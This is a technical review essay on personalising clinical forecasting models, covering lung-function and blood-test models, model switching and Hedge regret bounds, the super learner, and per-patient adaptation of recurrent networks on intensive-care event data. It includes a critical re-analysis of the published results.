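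The same problem arises in training. When Schulam and Saria fitted subtypes without individual and short-term terms, the model failed to find either the recovering or the rapidly declining curve. The number of subtypes is also not settled. *Probabilistic Clustering Using Multivariate Growth Mixture Model in Clinical Settings* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2026) jointly modelled two lung measures in 289 patients from the same registry, all with the same high-risk antibody. Two groups fitted best, one stable (150 patients) and one declining (139). This model also included a personal shift in level and updated each patient's group probabilities as measurements arrived.

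The 7.5% of patients whose PFVC fell by more than 10 points are the important ones for treatment decisions, because such a decline makes them candidates for aggressive immunosuppressive therapy. The full model predicted 31% of these declines and missed the other 69%, while the Gaussian process predicted 17%. Schulam and Saria also give "false-positive rates" of 81% for the full model and 90% for the Gaussian process. These are presumably the shares of predicted declines that didn't happen, since a conventional false-positive rate of 81% would make the full model worse than guessing.

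The model describes how the disease progresses without treatment that alters its course. Schulam and Saria argue that drugs for scleroderma gave only short-term relief, which the personal adjustments could account for, and that an effective long-term treatment would need its own term. Deaths can also distort the observed trend. *Lung function and skin fibrosis changes as predictors of survival* reports that lung function seemed to level off after some years because the patients with the worst lungs had died and dropped out of the average. The plateau disappeared once the researchers grouped patients by prognosis. Forecasts for years 8 to 25 can likewise be checked only on patients who were still attending the clinic.

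### Blood tests after heart surgery

Liu and Hauskrecht (2016), in *Learning Adaptive Forecasting Models from Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Data*, forecast blood tests for patients in hospital after heart surgery, using records that cover much less time. Liu's doctoral thesis, *Time Series Modeling of Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Data* (2016), gives the full results and describes the data as six series from the complete blood count, such as the red cell count and the average red cell volume. The 500 patients had an average of 17 observations each, with 400 patients used for training and 100 for testing.

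Their population model is a linear dynamical system:

zₜ = A · zₜ₋₁ + noise

yₜ = C · zₜ + noise

The hidden state z summarises the patient's condition, A describes how z changes from one step to the next, and C converts z into test results. The model is a simpler relative of the recurrent network, and like that network it tracks each patient through the hidden state, while A and C stay the same for everyone. *Predictive modeling of biomedical temporal data in healthcare applications* notes that such a system assumes evenly spaced observations. Hospital blood tests are taken at irregular intervals, so Liu interpolated the results at evenly spaced times.

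The second stage works on the residuals, the differences between the patient's actual results and the population model's forecasts. If the model forecasts a red cell count of 3.5 and the laboratory finds 3.3, the residual is −0.2. Liu fitted a Gaussian process to these residuals at their true times, with covariance

k(t, t′) = α · exp(−(t − t′)² / 2β²).

Here α sets how large the patient's deviations are and β sets how long they last. The final forecast is the population forecast plus the predicted residual. Far from the last observation, the predicted residual returns to zero, so the final forecast matches the population forecast. One version fitted a separate process to each blood test, and another modelled the tests jointly so that a deviation in one could help predict the others.

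The table shows the average percentage error of one-step forecasts. Each row includes all forecasts made once the patient had at least the stated number of observations.

| Observations so far | Population model | Plus separate residual models | Plus joint residual model | Patient-only linear system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.60 | 4.94 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 3.08 | 3.05 | 5.03 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 3.87 |
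| 20 | 2.79 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 3.16 |
| 30 | 3.04 | 2.52 | 2.61 | 3.07 |
| 60 | 3.17 | 2.75 | 2.72 | 2.97 |

For patients with long records, the approach outperforms both population and patient-specific models, as the paper's abstract claims. But in the first row, which covers nearly the whole stay, the personal correction raised the error from 2.96% to at least 3.60%. The methods perform equally well at ten observations, when the average patient has about seven left. Even this result may overstate the correction's benefit, because each row includes every later forecast, so good forecasts late in long stays can hide poor ones just after the tenth observation.

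Shrinkage should have prevented the early losses, but it probably failed because Liu estimated α and β from each patient's own residuals. The lung model's variances are available before a patient's first measurement, and they determine how much to discount it. A single residual of −0.2 isn't enough to tell whether this patient's deviations are usually large or whether they last. Liu attributes the poor start to having to fit the residual model to so little data. The same thesis also tries switching between shared and personal models, which the next section covers.

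Liu's baselines include population and personal averages, Gaussian processes and linear systems, but not persistence. Blood counts change slowly, so that omission matters.

### Starting from other patients' patterns

*Sparse multi-output Gaussian processes for online medical time series prediction* (Cheng, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2020) presents MedGP, which models four vital signs and 20 laboratory tests together. It first fits a Gaussian process to each reference patient and combines the results into a typical set of parameters, which describe how long deviations last, whether they follow a daily rhythm and how the measures vary together. The model for a new patient starts with these parameters, so it doesn't have to estimate everything from her data. After each observation, MedGP adjusts them by a small gradient step, using roughly the last 72 hours of her data.

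Cheng and colleagues tested it on 8,043 patients with sepsis, heart failure or tumours, and compared it with a version that kept the typical parameters fixed. Both versions use the patient's past measurements, so any difference in their results comes from updating the parameters. Updating significantly reduced the error for at least 12 of the 24 measures in every patient group. It also improved the 95% prediction intervals for all 24 measures in the three groups from Pennsylvania hospitals and for 18 in the intensive-care group from MIMIC-III.

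Copying the last value was a stronger baseline. MedGP was significantly better than copying for 18 to 20 measures in the Pennsylvania groups but for only 14 in intensive care. Copying did better on several blood-count measures, including three of the six in Liu's data, so some of Liu's gains might disappear if compared with copying.

MedGP's task was also easier than forecasting tomorrow's results, because it could use other measures taken at the same moment as the one it was predicting. For example, it could use the haemoglobin from the same blood sample to predict the red cell count. The model assumes that a patient's pattern of variation stays stable, so the researchers tested the sepsis patients only during recovery, after the period when a warning would have been most useful.

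### From measurements to hundreds of yes-or-no events

The closed-form updates in these models depend on normally distributed deviations. A daily event is either 1 or 0, so its residual can take only two values for any given forecast and isn't normally distributed. Adding corrections to probabilities can also give impossible results, such as 1.1 from a forecast of 0.9 and a personal correction of 0.2. A model can instead add the correction to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which always converts back to a valid probability. But the simple shrinkage formula then no longer holds, and each update needs an approximation.

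Some events do come from continuous measurements. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical events using Bayesian multivariate linear mixed models*, forecast four heart and lung measures in scleroderma and define complications as the crossing of a threshold. Their forecast is

population mean + CᵀV⁻¹ · (patient's past results − population means for them),

where V describes how the past results vary together and C how they vary with the future one. This is the shrinkage formula for several measures at once. It gives a whole distribution for the future value, and the share of that distribution beyond the threshold is the risk. Kim and colleagues transform the measures first to make them more nearly normal, and their method has gone into a hospital record system for clinical testing. But no measured value crosses a fixed line when a doctor orders a chest X-ray.

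A patient's risk of a rare event is also hard to estimate from a few days of data. Suppose an event occurs on 2% of days on average. A patient with a daily risk of 1% has a 95% chance of going five days without it, and one with a daily risk of 4% has an 82% chance. Five days without the event hardly distinguish the two patients, although one's risk is four times the other's.

Borrowing information from related events could help, but the number of relationships grows quickly with the number of event types. MedGP's 24 measures have 300 variances and covariances, while the 283 event types in Lee and Hauskrecht's data have 40,186. MedGP uses a compressed form with 1,114 parameters for its 24 measures. The same design would have about 13,000 parameters for 283 event types, and MedGP's method would fit them to each reference patient separately, but a five-day stay supplies only 1,415 values, most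 of them 0.

Lee and Hauskrecht's recurrent network avoids some of these difficulties because its forecasts remain valid probabilities however its parameters change, and it uses a single hidden state for all event types. But it has no equivalent of the variances of 16 and 37 in the lung example, so the size and number of gradient steps have to limit how much a few days of data can change its parameters.

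## Choosing or weighting shared and personal models

Another remedy runs several models side by side without changing them, some fitted to past patients and some to the current patient alone. It then chooses or combines their forecasts based on their errors so far on the current patient. Model switching uses a single model for each forecast, while weighting averages the forecasts of all the models and gives more weight to those with smaller errors.

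### Eight models for one patient's blood tests

Liu's thesis applies model switching to the same heart surgery patients as the residual corrections, and *A Personalized Predictive Framework for Multivariate Clinical Time Series* (Liu and Hauskrecht, 2017) later presented the method. The pool of models contains a simple mean, a linear dynamical system, a separate Gaussian process for each blood test, and a joint Gaussian process. Each has a population version fitted to the 400 training patients and a personal version that uses only the current patient's past results.

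When a new result arrives, the error of every model's forecast for it is known. The simplest switching rule, follow-the-leader, adds up each model's past errors and uses the model with the smallest total. Liu argues that this reacts too slowly when an infection, a bleed or a transfusion changes the patient's course, and replaces the total with a discounted loss:

M* = argminₘ Σᵢ wᵢ · eᵢₘ, with wᵢ = exp(−|t* − tᵢ| / γ)

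Here eᵢₘ is the error of model m on the result at time tᵢ, t* is the time of the next forecast, and γ sets how long old errors matter. A second version squares the time difference, so the weight on old errors falls faster. If γ is very large, all the weights approach 1 and the rule becomes plain follow-the-leader.

Suppose a patient had blood tests three, two and one days before the next forecast. The population model's errors were 1%, 1% and 4%, and the personal model's were 5%, 3% and 1%. Plain follow-the-leader picks the population model because its errors total 6%, against 9% for the personal model. With γ at one day, the weights are 0.05, 0.14 and 0.37, and the weighted totals are 1.66% for the population model and 1.02% for the personal one, so weighted follow-the-leader picks the personal model.

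The switch is right if the patient has changed and wrong if the 4% error was bad luck, and a few days of errors aren't enough to tell which. Suppose the population model is the better of two and has the smaller error on 60% of days, independently from day to day. A rule that picks whichever model has won more often picks the right one 60% of the time after one day, 68% after five days and 73% after nine. Discounting reduces the evidence further. With daily tests and γ at one day, the weighted total carries about as much information as two equally weighted days, no matter how long the patient stays. With γ at five days, it carries about as much as ten.

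### Results against the alternatives

The table shows the average percentage error of one-step forecasts for the 100 test patients. As with the residual corrections, each row includes all forecasts made once a patient had at least the number of observations it lists. "Similar patients" is a linear system refitted each time to the 100 training patients whose average blood results are closest to the current patient's. "Inverse-error average" weights each model in the pool by one divided by its total past error. Hedge, explained below, adjusts its weights exponentially.

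| Observations so far | Population linear system | Similar patients | Inverse-error average | Hedge | Follow-the-leader | Weighted follow-the-leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.16 | 3.43 | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 2.94 | 3.18 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| 15 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.94 | 3.18 | 2.87 | 2.82 |
| 20 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 2.84 | 2.71 |
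| 30 | 3.04 | 2.97 | 3.12 | 3.16 | 2.87 | 2.66 |
| 60 | 3.17 | 3.02 | 3.11 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.81 |

Over nearly the whole stay (the first row), the population model alone is better than every way of switching or averaging. Weighted follow-the-leader doesn't match it until 15 observations, and the average patient has 17. So for a typical patient, switching makes predictions worse for most of the stay, and little time remains to make up the loss.

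Weighted follow-the-leader seems to improve predictions for patients with long records. From 30 observations on, its error is 2.66, compared with 2.87 for the best single model in the pool, the population version of the separate Gaussian processes. Most of this improvement seems to come from giving recent errors more weight, because plain follow-the-leader can also settle on a different model for each patient, yet its error is still 2.87.

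The comparison with Hedge and the averages is less informative than it looks, because the pool includes some very poor models, such as the population mean, which has an error of 6.80 in the first row and 10.26 in the last. Follow-the-leader can ignore such a model completely, while an average always gives it some weight. Hedge also can't benefit when two models err in opposite directions, because it picks one model at random according to the weights. I expect a pool of three or four decent models would narrow the gap.

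The groups of similar patients have the lowest error with 100 members. From 30 observations on, that error is 2.97, compared with 3.12 for groups of 50 and 3.07 for all 400 patients. The comparison didn't include a random group of 100, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to similarity.

Liu also claims in the thesis chapter's summary that switching outperforms other ways of adapting to a patient, but the chapter's results don't support that. The residual correction has the lower error from four observations on (2.57 against 2.71 at 20 observations), and Liu reports no statistically significant difference between the two approaches. The reported lack of significance is puzzling for the first row, where switching has the lower error (3.24 against 3.64) and the standard errors are only 0.05 and 0.06.

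### When the leader is wrong every day

Follow-the-leader has a known systematic weakness. Suppose a patient has dialysis every other day, and model A is right on dialysis days and model B on the days between. Each forecast is scored from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong), except that A gets 0.5 on the first day to break the symmetry.

| Day | Loss of A | Loss of B | Earlier total, A | Earlier total, B | Model used | Its loss |
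|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (tie) | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | A | 1 |

After ten days, follow-the-leader has lost 9.5. Using A throughout would have cost 4.5, and B throughout 5.

Discounting doesn't help, and it can cause the problem in cases where plain follow-the-leader would avoid it. If B had been wrong on two days before the alternation began, A's lead would have kept the plain rule on A, and it would have been wrong only every other day. But if the weight of an error halves each day, A loses that lead with its next mistake, and the discounted rule is wrong every day.

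### What Hedge guarantees

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, avoids this by always leaving every model some chance of being chosen. Every model starts with a weight of 1. After each day, Hedge multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η is a learning rate. It then picks a model for the next day, with each model's probability proportional to its weight. In the dialysis example, with η at 0.74, Hedge's expected loss over ten days is 5.58.

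The usual measure of such a method is its regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. Let N be the number of models, T the number of forecasts, L_H Hedge's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best model. For losses between 0 and 1, we can analyze the regret using only W, the sum of the weights.

At the end, W is at least as large as the best model's own weight, exp(−ηL*). W also started at N, and a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that each day multiplies it by at most exp(−η · Hedge's expected loss that day + η²/8). Together these give

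exp(−ηL*) ≤ W ≤ N · exp(−ηL_H + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

L_H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

The bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it does not require stable patients or independent errors. In the dialysis example, the bound is 1.86 and the actual regret is 1.08. Because the bound grows only with the square root of T, the regret per forecast shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer.

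A hospital stay is too short for the bound to guarantee much. With four models and ten days, the bound on loss beyond the best model's is √(10 × 1.386 / 2) = 2.63 in total, or 0.26 a day. If the loss is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, the bound allows an average loss of 0.26 even when the best model is perfect. That is slightly worse than forecasting 0.5 every day, which gives a loss of 0.25. For Liu's eight models and 17 observations, the bound is 0.25 per forecast. If no percentage error exceeded 10, that would be about 2.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the population model's entire error.

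The bound also compares Hedge with one model used for the whole stay, but the best model may change during that time. To extend the comparison to schedules with at most one change, Hedge can treat each schedule as a model. With four models and ten days, there are 4 schedules without a change and 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 with one, so the bound rises to 4.86, or 0.49 a day.

These are worst cases, and real regret is usually smaller. A better guarantee holds under log loss if the models forecast probabilities and the method takes a weighted average of them. Suppose model m starts with weight πₘ, the starting weights sum to 1, and after each day the method multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened. The average then assigns the patient's whole record at least πₘ times the probability that model m assigned it, so its total log loss exceeds model m's by at most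 ln(1/πₘ). With four models that start with equal weights, this bound is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in total, however long the stay lasts.

Averaged over ten days, that is 0.14 a day. In the lactate example, knowing that a patient was type A reduced the expected loss by about 0.22 a day compared with the memoryless forecast, so the extra loss from having to find the right model could cancel more than half of the benefit.

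### The Personalized Online Super Learner

A good mixture can also beat every model in the pool, an advantage of averaging that regret bounds don't show. Suppose a population model's estimate of a patient's usual blood pressure is 4 mmHg too high, a squared error of 16. A personal model uses the average of n readings from the patient, which scatter around her usual level with a variance of 64, so its expected squared error is 64/n. The best weight on the personal model is then n / (n + 4).

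| Readings | Best weight on personal model | Population error | Personal error | Error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 16 | 64 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 16 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 16 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

After four readings, the two models are equally good, so a switching method gains nothing by choosing between them, while averaging them halves the error. The average follows the shrinkage formula from the lung model, but the method has to learn the weights from the models' past errors because it isn't given the values 16 and 64.

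*Personalized Online Machine Learning* (Malenica et al., 2021) presents the Personalized Online Super Learner, a general method for choosing or weighting shared and personal models. Its candidates can include pooled learners, trained on many patients' series, and individual learners, trained on one patient's series. Some update as data arrive and others stay fixed. The method builds on the super learner, an earlier technique for combining prediction algorithms. The discrete form picks the algorithm with the lowest error on data it wasn't trained on, and the ensemble form finds the best weighted combination.

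An ordinary super learner measures those errors by cross-validation: it divides people at random into groups, trains on all but one group and tests on the remaining one. Randomly dividing one patient's days would let a model train on Thursday and then "forecast" Wednesday. Online cross-validation keeps the days in order. Each learner trains on the data up to Monday and forecasts Tuesday, then trains up to Tuesday and forecasts Wednesday, and so on. For a squared-error loss, the ensemble weights αc for the learners c minimise

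Σₜ (yₜ − Σc αc · ŷₜ,c)²,

where yₜ is what happened and ŷₜ,c is the forecast that learner c made beforehand. A common restriction is that the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. As the individual learners improve with more data, their past errors fall relative to those of the pooled learners, and the weights move towards them.

The method can adjust the degree of personalisation by choosing weights that minimise the loss on this patient alone or on everyone who shares certain baseline characteristics. The later journal version, *Personalized online ensemble machine learning with applications for dynamic data streams* (2023), also handles patients who enter and leave while the method is running.

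Malenica and colleagues compared the method with other ways of combining models and other online learning methods, in various simulations and one medical application. They report that it forecast reliably for both short and long series and adjusted when the process generating the data changed.

They also prove that, as observations accumulate, the method performs about as well as an oracle that picks the best option from the pool knowing each one's true expected error. That result is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish whether ten days is enough.

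### Getting a useful guarantee in a short stay

The most direct solution is to collect more data per patient. With four models, the Hedge bound on regret falls below 0.1 per forecast after 70 forecasts and below 0.05 after 278. In *Personalized glucose forecasting for type 2 diabetes using data assimilation*, weighted averages of several glucose models improved the forecasts for all participants after 100 measurements, though choosing the best weighting scheme sometimes took another 50.

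Patients on chronic dialysis accumulate long personal records. *Personalised dynamic super learning* (Chatton, Bally and colleagues, 2023) adapted the super learner to hemodiafiltration, a form of dialysis that also filters a large volume of fluid through the blood. Trials suggest aiming for at least 23 or 24 litres per session, and a forecast made beforehand would let staff lengthen a session that looked likely to fall short. All the patients had at least 28 consecutive sessions, and follow-up lasted up to nearly five years. The combined forecast had a lower median error than the individual learners in its pool. It also did better on discrimination, agreement between average forecasts and average outcomes, and net benefit, which weighs useful interventions against unnecessary ones. But these patients repeat the same procedure many times, so their own past is far more informative than three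 days of intensive care records.

For short stays, a hospital can learn the switching rule from earlier patients. Liu's results suggest using the population model for the first 15 observations and allowing switching only after that. Past patients' data could also determine γ, which models to include in the pool, and how much better a personal model must perform before it takes over. Morino, Hirata and colleagues (2015) similarly used earlier patients' data in *Predicting disease progression from short biomarker series using expert advice algorithm*, which extends the theory behind Hedge to patients with very short histories.

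Learning the rule this way also gives a tighter guarantee, for the same reason that global forecasting methods have tighter bounds than local ones. Suppose a hospital tries 1,000 switching rules on 4,000 independent past patients and measures each patient's average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. With 95% probability, the chosen rule's expected loss on new patients from the same population is within 0.04 of its average on the past patients. Because this guarantee covers only the average over patients, the rule can still do badly for a rare type of patient.

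Giving the population model most of the starting weight can protect each individual patient. If it starts with 90% of the weight in the log-loss average, the average's total loss over any patient's stay can exceed the population model's by at most ln(1/0.9) = 0.11. Lee and Hauskrecht also keep the population model in the pool when they switch between models of intensive-care events, but without a bound of this kind.

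Giving the population model 90% of the starting weight slows adaptation. If three personal models share the remaining 10% equally, each starts with 1/27 of the population model's weight and needs a total log-loss advantage of ln 27 ≈ 3.3 to catch up. At 0.22 a day, the difference in the lactate example, that takes about 15 days.

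## Adapting a network to each intensive-care patient

A recurrent network has no personal term like the lung model's b₀, so a personal correction has to change the network's parameters. Lee and Hauskrecht (2021) tested a self-adapted model that starts each day from a fresh copy of the population model.

### The experiment and the algorithm

The cohort is the same 5,137 MIMIC-III patients, with 80% used for training and the rest for testing. In this version the network forecasts 348 event types for the next 24-hour window, 84 of them physiological. The input vector is longer, at 449 entries, because of the high, normal and low labels. The population model is the same GRU network, with 512 hidden numbers.

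After each new window t, the algorithm does the following for the current patient:

1. Copy the population model.
2. Run the copy over the patient's past windows and compare each forecast with what happened next. Add up the errors as a discounted loss, Lₜ = Σᵢ K(t, i) · e(yᵢ₊₁, ŷᵢ₊₁), where i runs from 1 to t − 1, e is the binary cross-entropy and K(t, i) = exp(−(t − i)/γ), the same form of discount as in Liu's switching rule.
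3. Take a gradient step that lowers Lₜ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a step improves the loss by less than 0.0001, then use the copy to forecast window t + 1.

The next night starts again from the population model, so a bad update can't carry over into later ones.

Lee and Hauskrecht set the bandwidth γ to 3 days, so an error from one day ago has a weight of exp(−1/3) = 0.72, one from three days ago 0.37, and one from seven days ago 0.10. However long the patient stays, the loss never contains more information than about six equally weighted days would.

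For the pneumonia patient, Wednesday night's update learns from two past forecasts, Tuesday's with a weight of 0.51 and Wednesday's with a weight of 0.72. The forecasts in the table are invented. Each day's error is 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, minus the forecast. For each event type, the last column gives the weighted sum of the two errors. The sum's sign and size show which way and how strongly the first gradient step pushes the event's score.

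| Event type | Tuesday: forecast, outcome | Wednesday: forecast, outcome | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 0.05, no | 0.10, yes | +0.62 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.50, no | 0.50, yes | +0.10 |
| Lactate test | 0.80, yes | 0.80, no | −0.47 |
| Dialysis | 0.02, no | 0.02, no | −0.02 |

The update raises the predicted probability of insulin because the patient received it when the model had rated it unlikely, and lowers that of a lactate test because she missed one. She has never had dialysis, so the update can only use its absence from her record.

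### How far one update can go

The copy has far more parameters than a stay has data. The output layer alone, U and b in the network's last equation, has 178,524 parameters (512 × 348 weights and 348 biases). Each day supplies 348 new labels, one per event type. By the fifth night of a stay, only four past forecasts can be checked, so each event type has four labels for fitting its 513 parameters in this layer. The layer can fit all four almost perfectly, and the stopping rule doesn't guard against overfitting because it depends only on the loss on the days used for training.

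The step size therefore strongly affects how far the copy moves from the population model before it stops. Lee and Hauskrecht use Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. If Adam starts afresh at every update, its first step moves each parameter by about the learning rate, 0.005, whether the gradient is large or tiny.

An event's score adds up 512 of these small changes, so their combined effect can be large. Suppose the hidden values average 0.3 in size. After a first step on a single day's errors, the log-odds of every event at that hidden state shift by about 0.005 × (1 + 512 × 0.3) = 0.77. A forecast of 0.10 becomes 0.19 if the event occurred and 0.05 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.01 for a rare event that didn't occur drops to 0.005, so one step would halve the stated risk of a complication after one day without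 it. The weak push on dialysis in the table would produce nearly the same step as the strong push on insulin.

Adaptation uses the same learning rate as the population model's training, and neither that rate nor γ seems to have been tuned for adaptation using data from past patients.

### Why the output layer is nearly enough

Lee and Hauskrecht also tried updating only part of the copy. Averaged over the days of the stay, AUPRC was 29.61 for the population model, 41.13 after adapting all parameters, and 40.89 after adapting only the output layer. Adapting the output layer alone, about a sixth of the network, achieved 98% of the gain. It also takes less computation, because the hidden states don't change and only have to be computed once.

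The reason becomes clearer from what a plain gradient step does to the output layer. With learning rate η, it changes tonight's score for event type j by

η · Σᵢ K(t, i) · (yᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − ŷᵢ₊₁,ⱼ) · (1 + hᵢ · hₜ).

The first two factors inside the sum give the net push from the table. The last factor gives a past error more weight if the patient's hidden state that day resembled tonight's. Hidden states from the same stay are probably quite similar. If so, the correction is close to a fixed shift for each event type, upward if she has had the event more often than forecast and downward if less often. If patients differ mainly in how often they have each event, this shift captures most of what can be learned about them, and changing how the network updates its memory adds little.

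Training only the last layer is also common in other work. In its simplest setting, *EHRAdapt* (2026), a model of patient records, freezes the main network and trains a new final part for each prediction task. That part is the same for every patient.

### The same idea in language models

In 2010, before the method was used in hospitals, Mikolov and colleagues proposed updating neural language models on the sequence they are currently predicting, and called this dynamic evaluation. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) developed it further. The 2021 hospital paper doesn't cite this work, but a paper by the same two researchers a year later does.

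The language version splits a text into short segments, for example five words each. The model predicts a segment, takes one gradient step on its errors, and moves on to the next segment with the changed parameters. It doesn't restart from the trained model, so Krause and colleagues add a term that pulls the parameters back:

θ ← θ − η∇L + λ(θ_trained − θ)

If λ is 0.01, for example, each update loses 1% of its effect at every later step. This decay serves the same purpose as the discount K in the hospital version, and it also limits how far the parameters can drift. The hospital algorithm has no such decay during its gradient steps.

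Dynamic evaluation worked well on text. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, it cut a strong recurrent network's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) from 66.1 to 44.3. On *Wall Street Journal* articles, perplexity fell from 57.7 to 51.1. On a third data set, predicted character by character, the loss fell from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character, and a version that adapted only 0.5% as many parameters still reached 1.13. *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019) applied the method to transformers.

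Two of Krause and colleagues' findings matter for patients. First, the adapted model's advantage over the fixed one became noticeable after a few hundred characters and, on text like the training data, stopped growing after 2,000 to 3,000. A short stay contains only a handful of windows, though each covers hundreds of events. Second, when a model trained mostly on English adapted to Spanish parliamentary debate, the benefit was much larger and kept growing. The test patients in MIMIC-III come from the same hospital as the training patients, which is closer to the English case, so the MIMIC-III experiment didn't test the situation in which adaptation should help most.

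Krause and colleagues also tuned the settings of the update on separate validation text before measuring anything on the test text.

### A total that rises more than its parts

The gain of 11.5 points looks very large, given that two other kinds of shared network, one built around attention to past windows, scored 29.67 and 30.81. But the results look quite different in the table where Lee and Hauskrecht scored new and repeated events separately. In 2023 they reran the experiment on the same number of patients, with 283 event types, and adapted only the output layer.

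| AUPRC | All events | New events | Repeated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, population model | 29.61 | 15.85 | 52.04 |
| 2021, self-adapted model | 41.13 | 11.11 | 52.83 |
| 2023, population model | 37.54 | 16.29 | 48.19 |
| 2023, self-adapted model | 46.25 | 13.00 | 48.17 |

(The population model's total is higher in 2023 partly because the event list changed. It replaced 84 physiological events, including some very rare heart rhythms, with 19 mostly common ones.)

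Adaptation makes forecasts of new events worse, by 30% in 2021 and 20% in 2023. This would be expected from training on days when the event never happened, which lowers the predicted risk. The reduction can vary because patients differ in how many uneventful days they have had and how many gradient steps they have received. Because the reductions are unequal, they can change how patients rank against each other. Lee and Hauskrecht therefore let the system switch back to the population model, as the next section describes.

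The strange part is the total. In 2023 it rises by 8.7 points although one group gets worse and the other doesn't move.

This is possible, because the total also depends on how the model ranks patients in one group against patients in the other. Take a drug and six patients. P, Q and R have had it before, and S, T and U haven't. Tomorrow P, Q and U will get it. Two models rank them from most to least likely:

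| Rank | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S (no) | P (yes) |
| 2 | P (yes) | R (no) |
| 3 | U (yes) | Q (yes) |
| 4 | R (no) | S (no) |
| 5 | Q (yes) | U (yes) |
| 6 | T (no) | T (no) |

Both models put P, R and Q in the same order, and S, U and T in the same order, so their average precision within each group is identical, at 83 for the patients who have had the drug and 50 for those who haven't. Over all six patients, model 1 scores 59 and model 2 scores 76. Model 2 scores higher only because it ranks everyone who has had the drug above everyone who hasn't.

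So one reading of the results is that adaptation mostly teaches the network to rank events the patient has already had above the rest. That would have some value, but the persistence baseline does much the same without gradient descent, by copying today's window. Neither paper includes this baseline. The omission is odd, since *Clinical Event Time-series Modeling with Periodic Events* (Lee and Hauskrecht, 2020) starts from the observation that many events in hospital records repeat at regular intervals.

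There is some evidence against this reading. *Learning to Adapt Dynamic Clinical Event Sequences with Residual Mixture of Experts* (Lee and Hauskrecht, 2022) mainly tests a different method, but one of its baselines is a logistic regression on the same cohort and the same 348 targets. The regression's input is a list of which events the patient has had at any point in the stay, so it can easily rank patients who have had a drug above those who haven't. It scored 27.93, below the GRU network's 30.44 and far below 41. If that ranking were enough to gain 11 points, the regression should have gained them too.

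I don't consider this decisive, though. The regression's input is the same whether a drug was given once on the first day or every day since, so it doesn't show whether a course of treatment is still running. Copying today's window would do better on that point. A count of how many of the last three days included the event would be an even fairer comparison.

### How the averaging changes the gain

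The regression's score also uses a different average from the headline results. The 2022 scores average over event types, while for the headline scores the researchers calculate AUPRC for each day of the stay and then take the mean of the 19 days.

This makes little difference for the population model (30.44 against 29.61), but it seems to matter a great deal for the self-adapted model. The appendix of the 2023 paper lists AUPRC for every event type, but its headings appear to be off by one column, because the column headed "CNN" repeats each event's frequency. Shifting the headings by one column gives population scores of 19.6 for extubation (taking a patient off the breathing tube) and 63.3 for the antiviral drug acyclovir. The 2022 paper reports 19.9 and 62.2 for the same kind of network, so the correction is almost certainly right.

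With the columns corrected, some of the scores are:

| Event type | Population model | Self-adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 1.4 | 52.5 |
| Ampicillin | 21.2 | 60.5 |
| Acyclovir | 63.3 | 76.5 |
| Haemodialysis | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Blood potassium test | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Lactate test | 63.7 | 57.7 |
| Chest tube removal | 21.2 | 6.3 |
| Extubation | 19.6 | 7.8 |
| Intubation | 8.1 | 4.3 |

Adaptation improves predictions of drugs that a patient gets day after day, such as antibiotics. It does badly on events that happen once and change the situation, such as taking out a breathing tube, because a patient who had the event yesterday is less likely to have it tomorrow. It even scores a few points lower on routine blood tests that nearly everyone has every day.

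The average gain across the 65 medications is about 7.5 points, while the other three categories lose slightly on average. Across all event types, the gain is about 1.4 points, compared with 8.7 in the headline figures for the same model.

Averaging by day can inflate the gain because days with few patients count as much as days with many. In 2021 the gap between the two models was small on the first three days and grew during the stay. The last seven days make up 37% of the 19-day average but, by the paper's patient counts, only 11% of the patient-days.

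Scores on those late days are also very unstable. An event with a frequency of 1% would occur about once among 132 patients. If it occurs once, average precision is 100 divided by the rank the model gives that patient, so it is 100 if she is ranked first but 50 if she is ranked second. If the event is being given a drug that she has had all week, a self-adapted model will probably rank her first.

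Combining the days creates a different problem, because the score then compares forecasts made after two days of adaptation with forecasts made after ten. These forecasts may be on different scales, since more past days allow larger changes. That could explain the losses on routine blood tests, and 1.4 points may therefore understate the effect of adaptation within a given day.

Lee and Hauskrecht don't explain how they averaged the scores for new and repeated events. If they combined all days for those scores but not for the total, that explains most of the puzzle, but most of the gain also disappears.

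The two papers also differ on when adaptation helps. In the 2021 paper, its advantage grew over time. In the 2023 paper, the self-adapted model was clearly ahead of the population model on days 1 to 3 but almost level with it on day 19. Each paper uses a single split into training and test patients and gives no confidence intervals, so chance could explain part of the difference.

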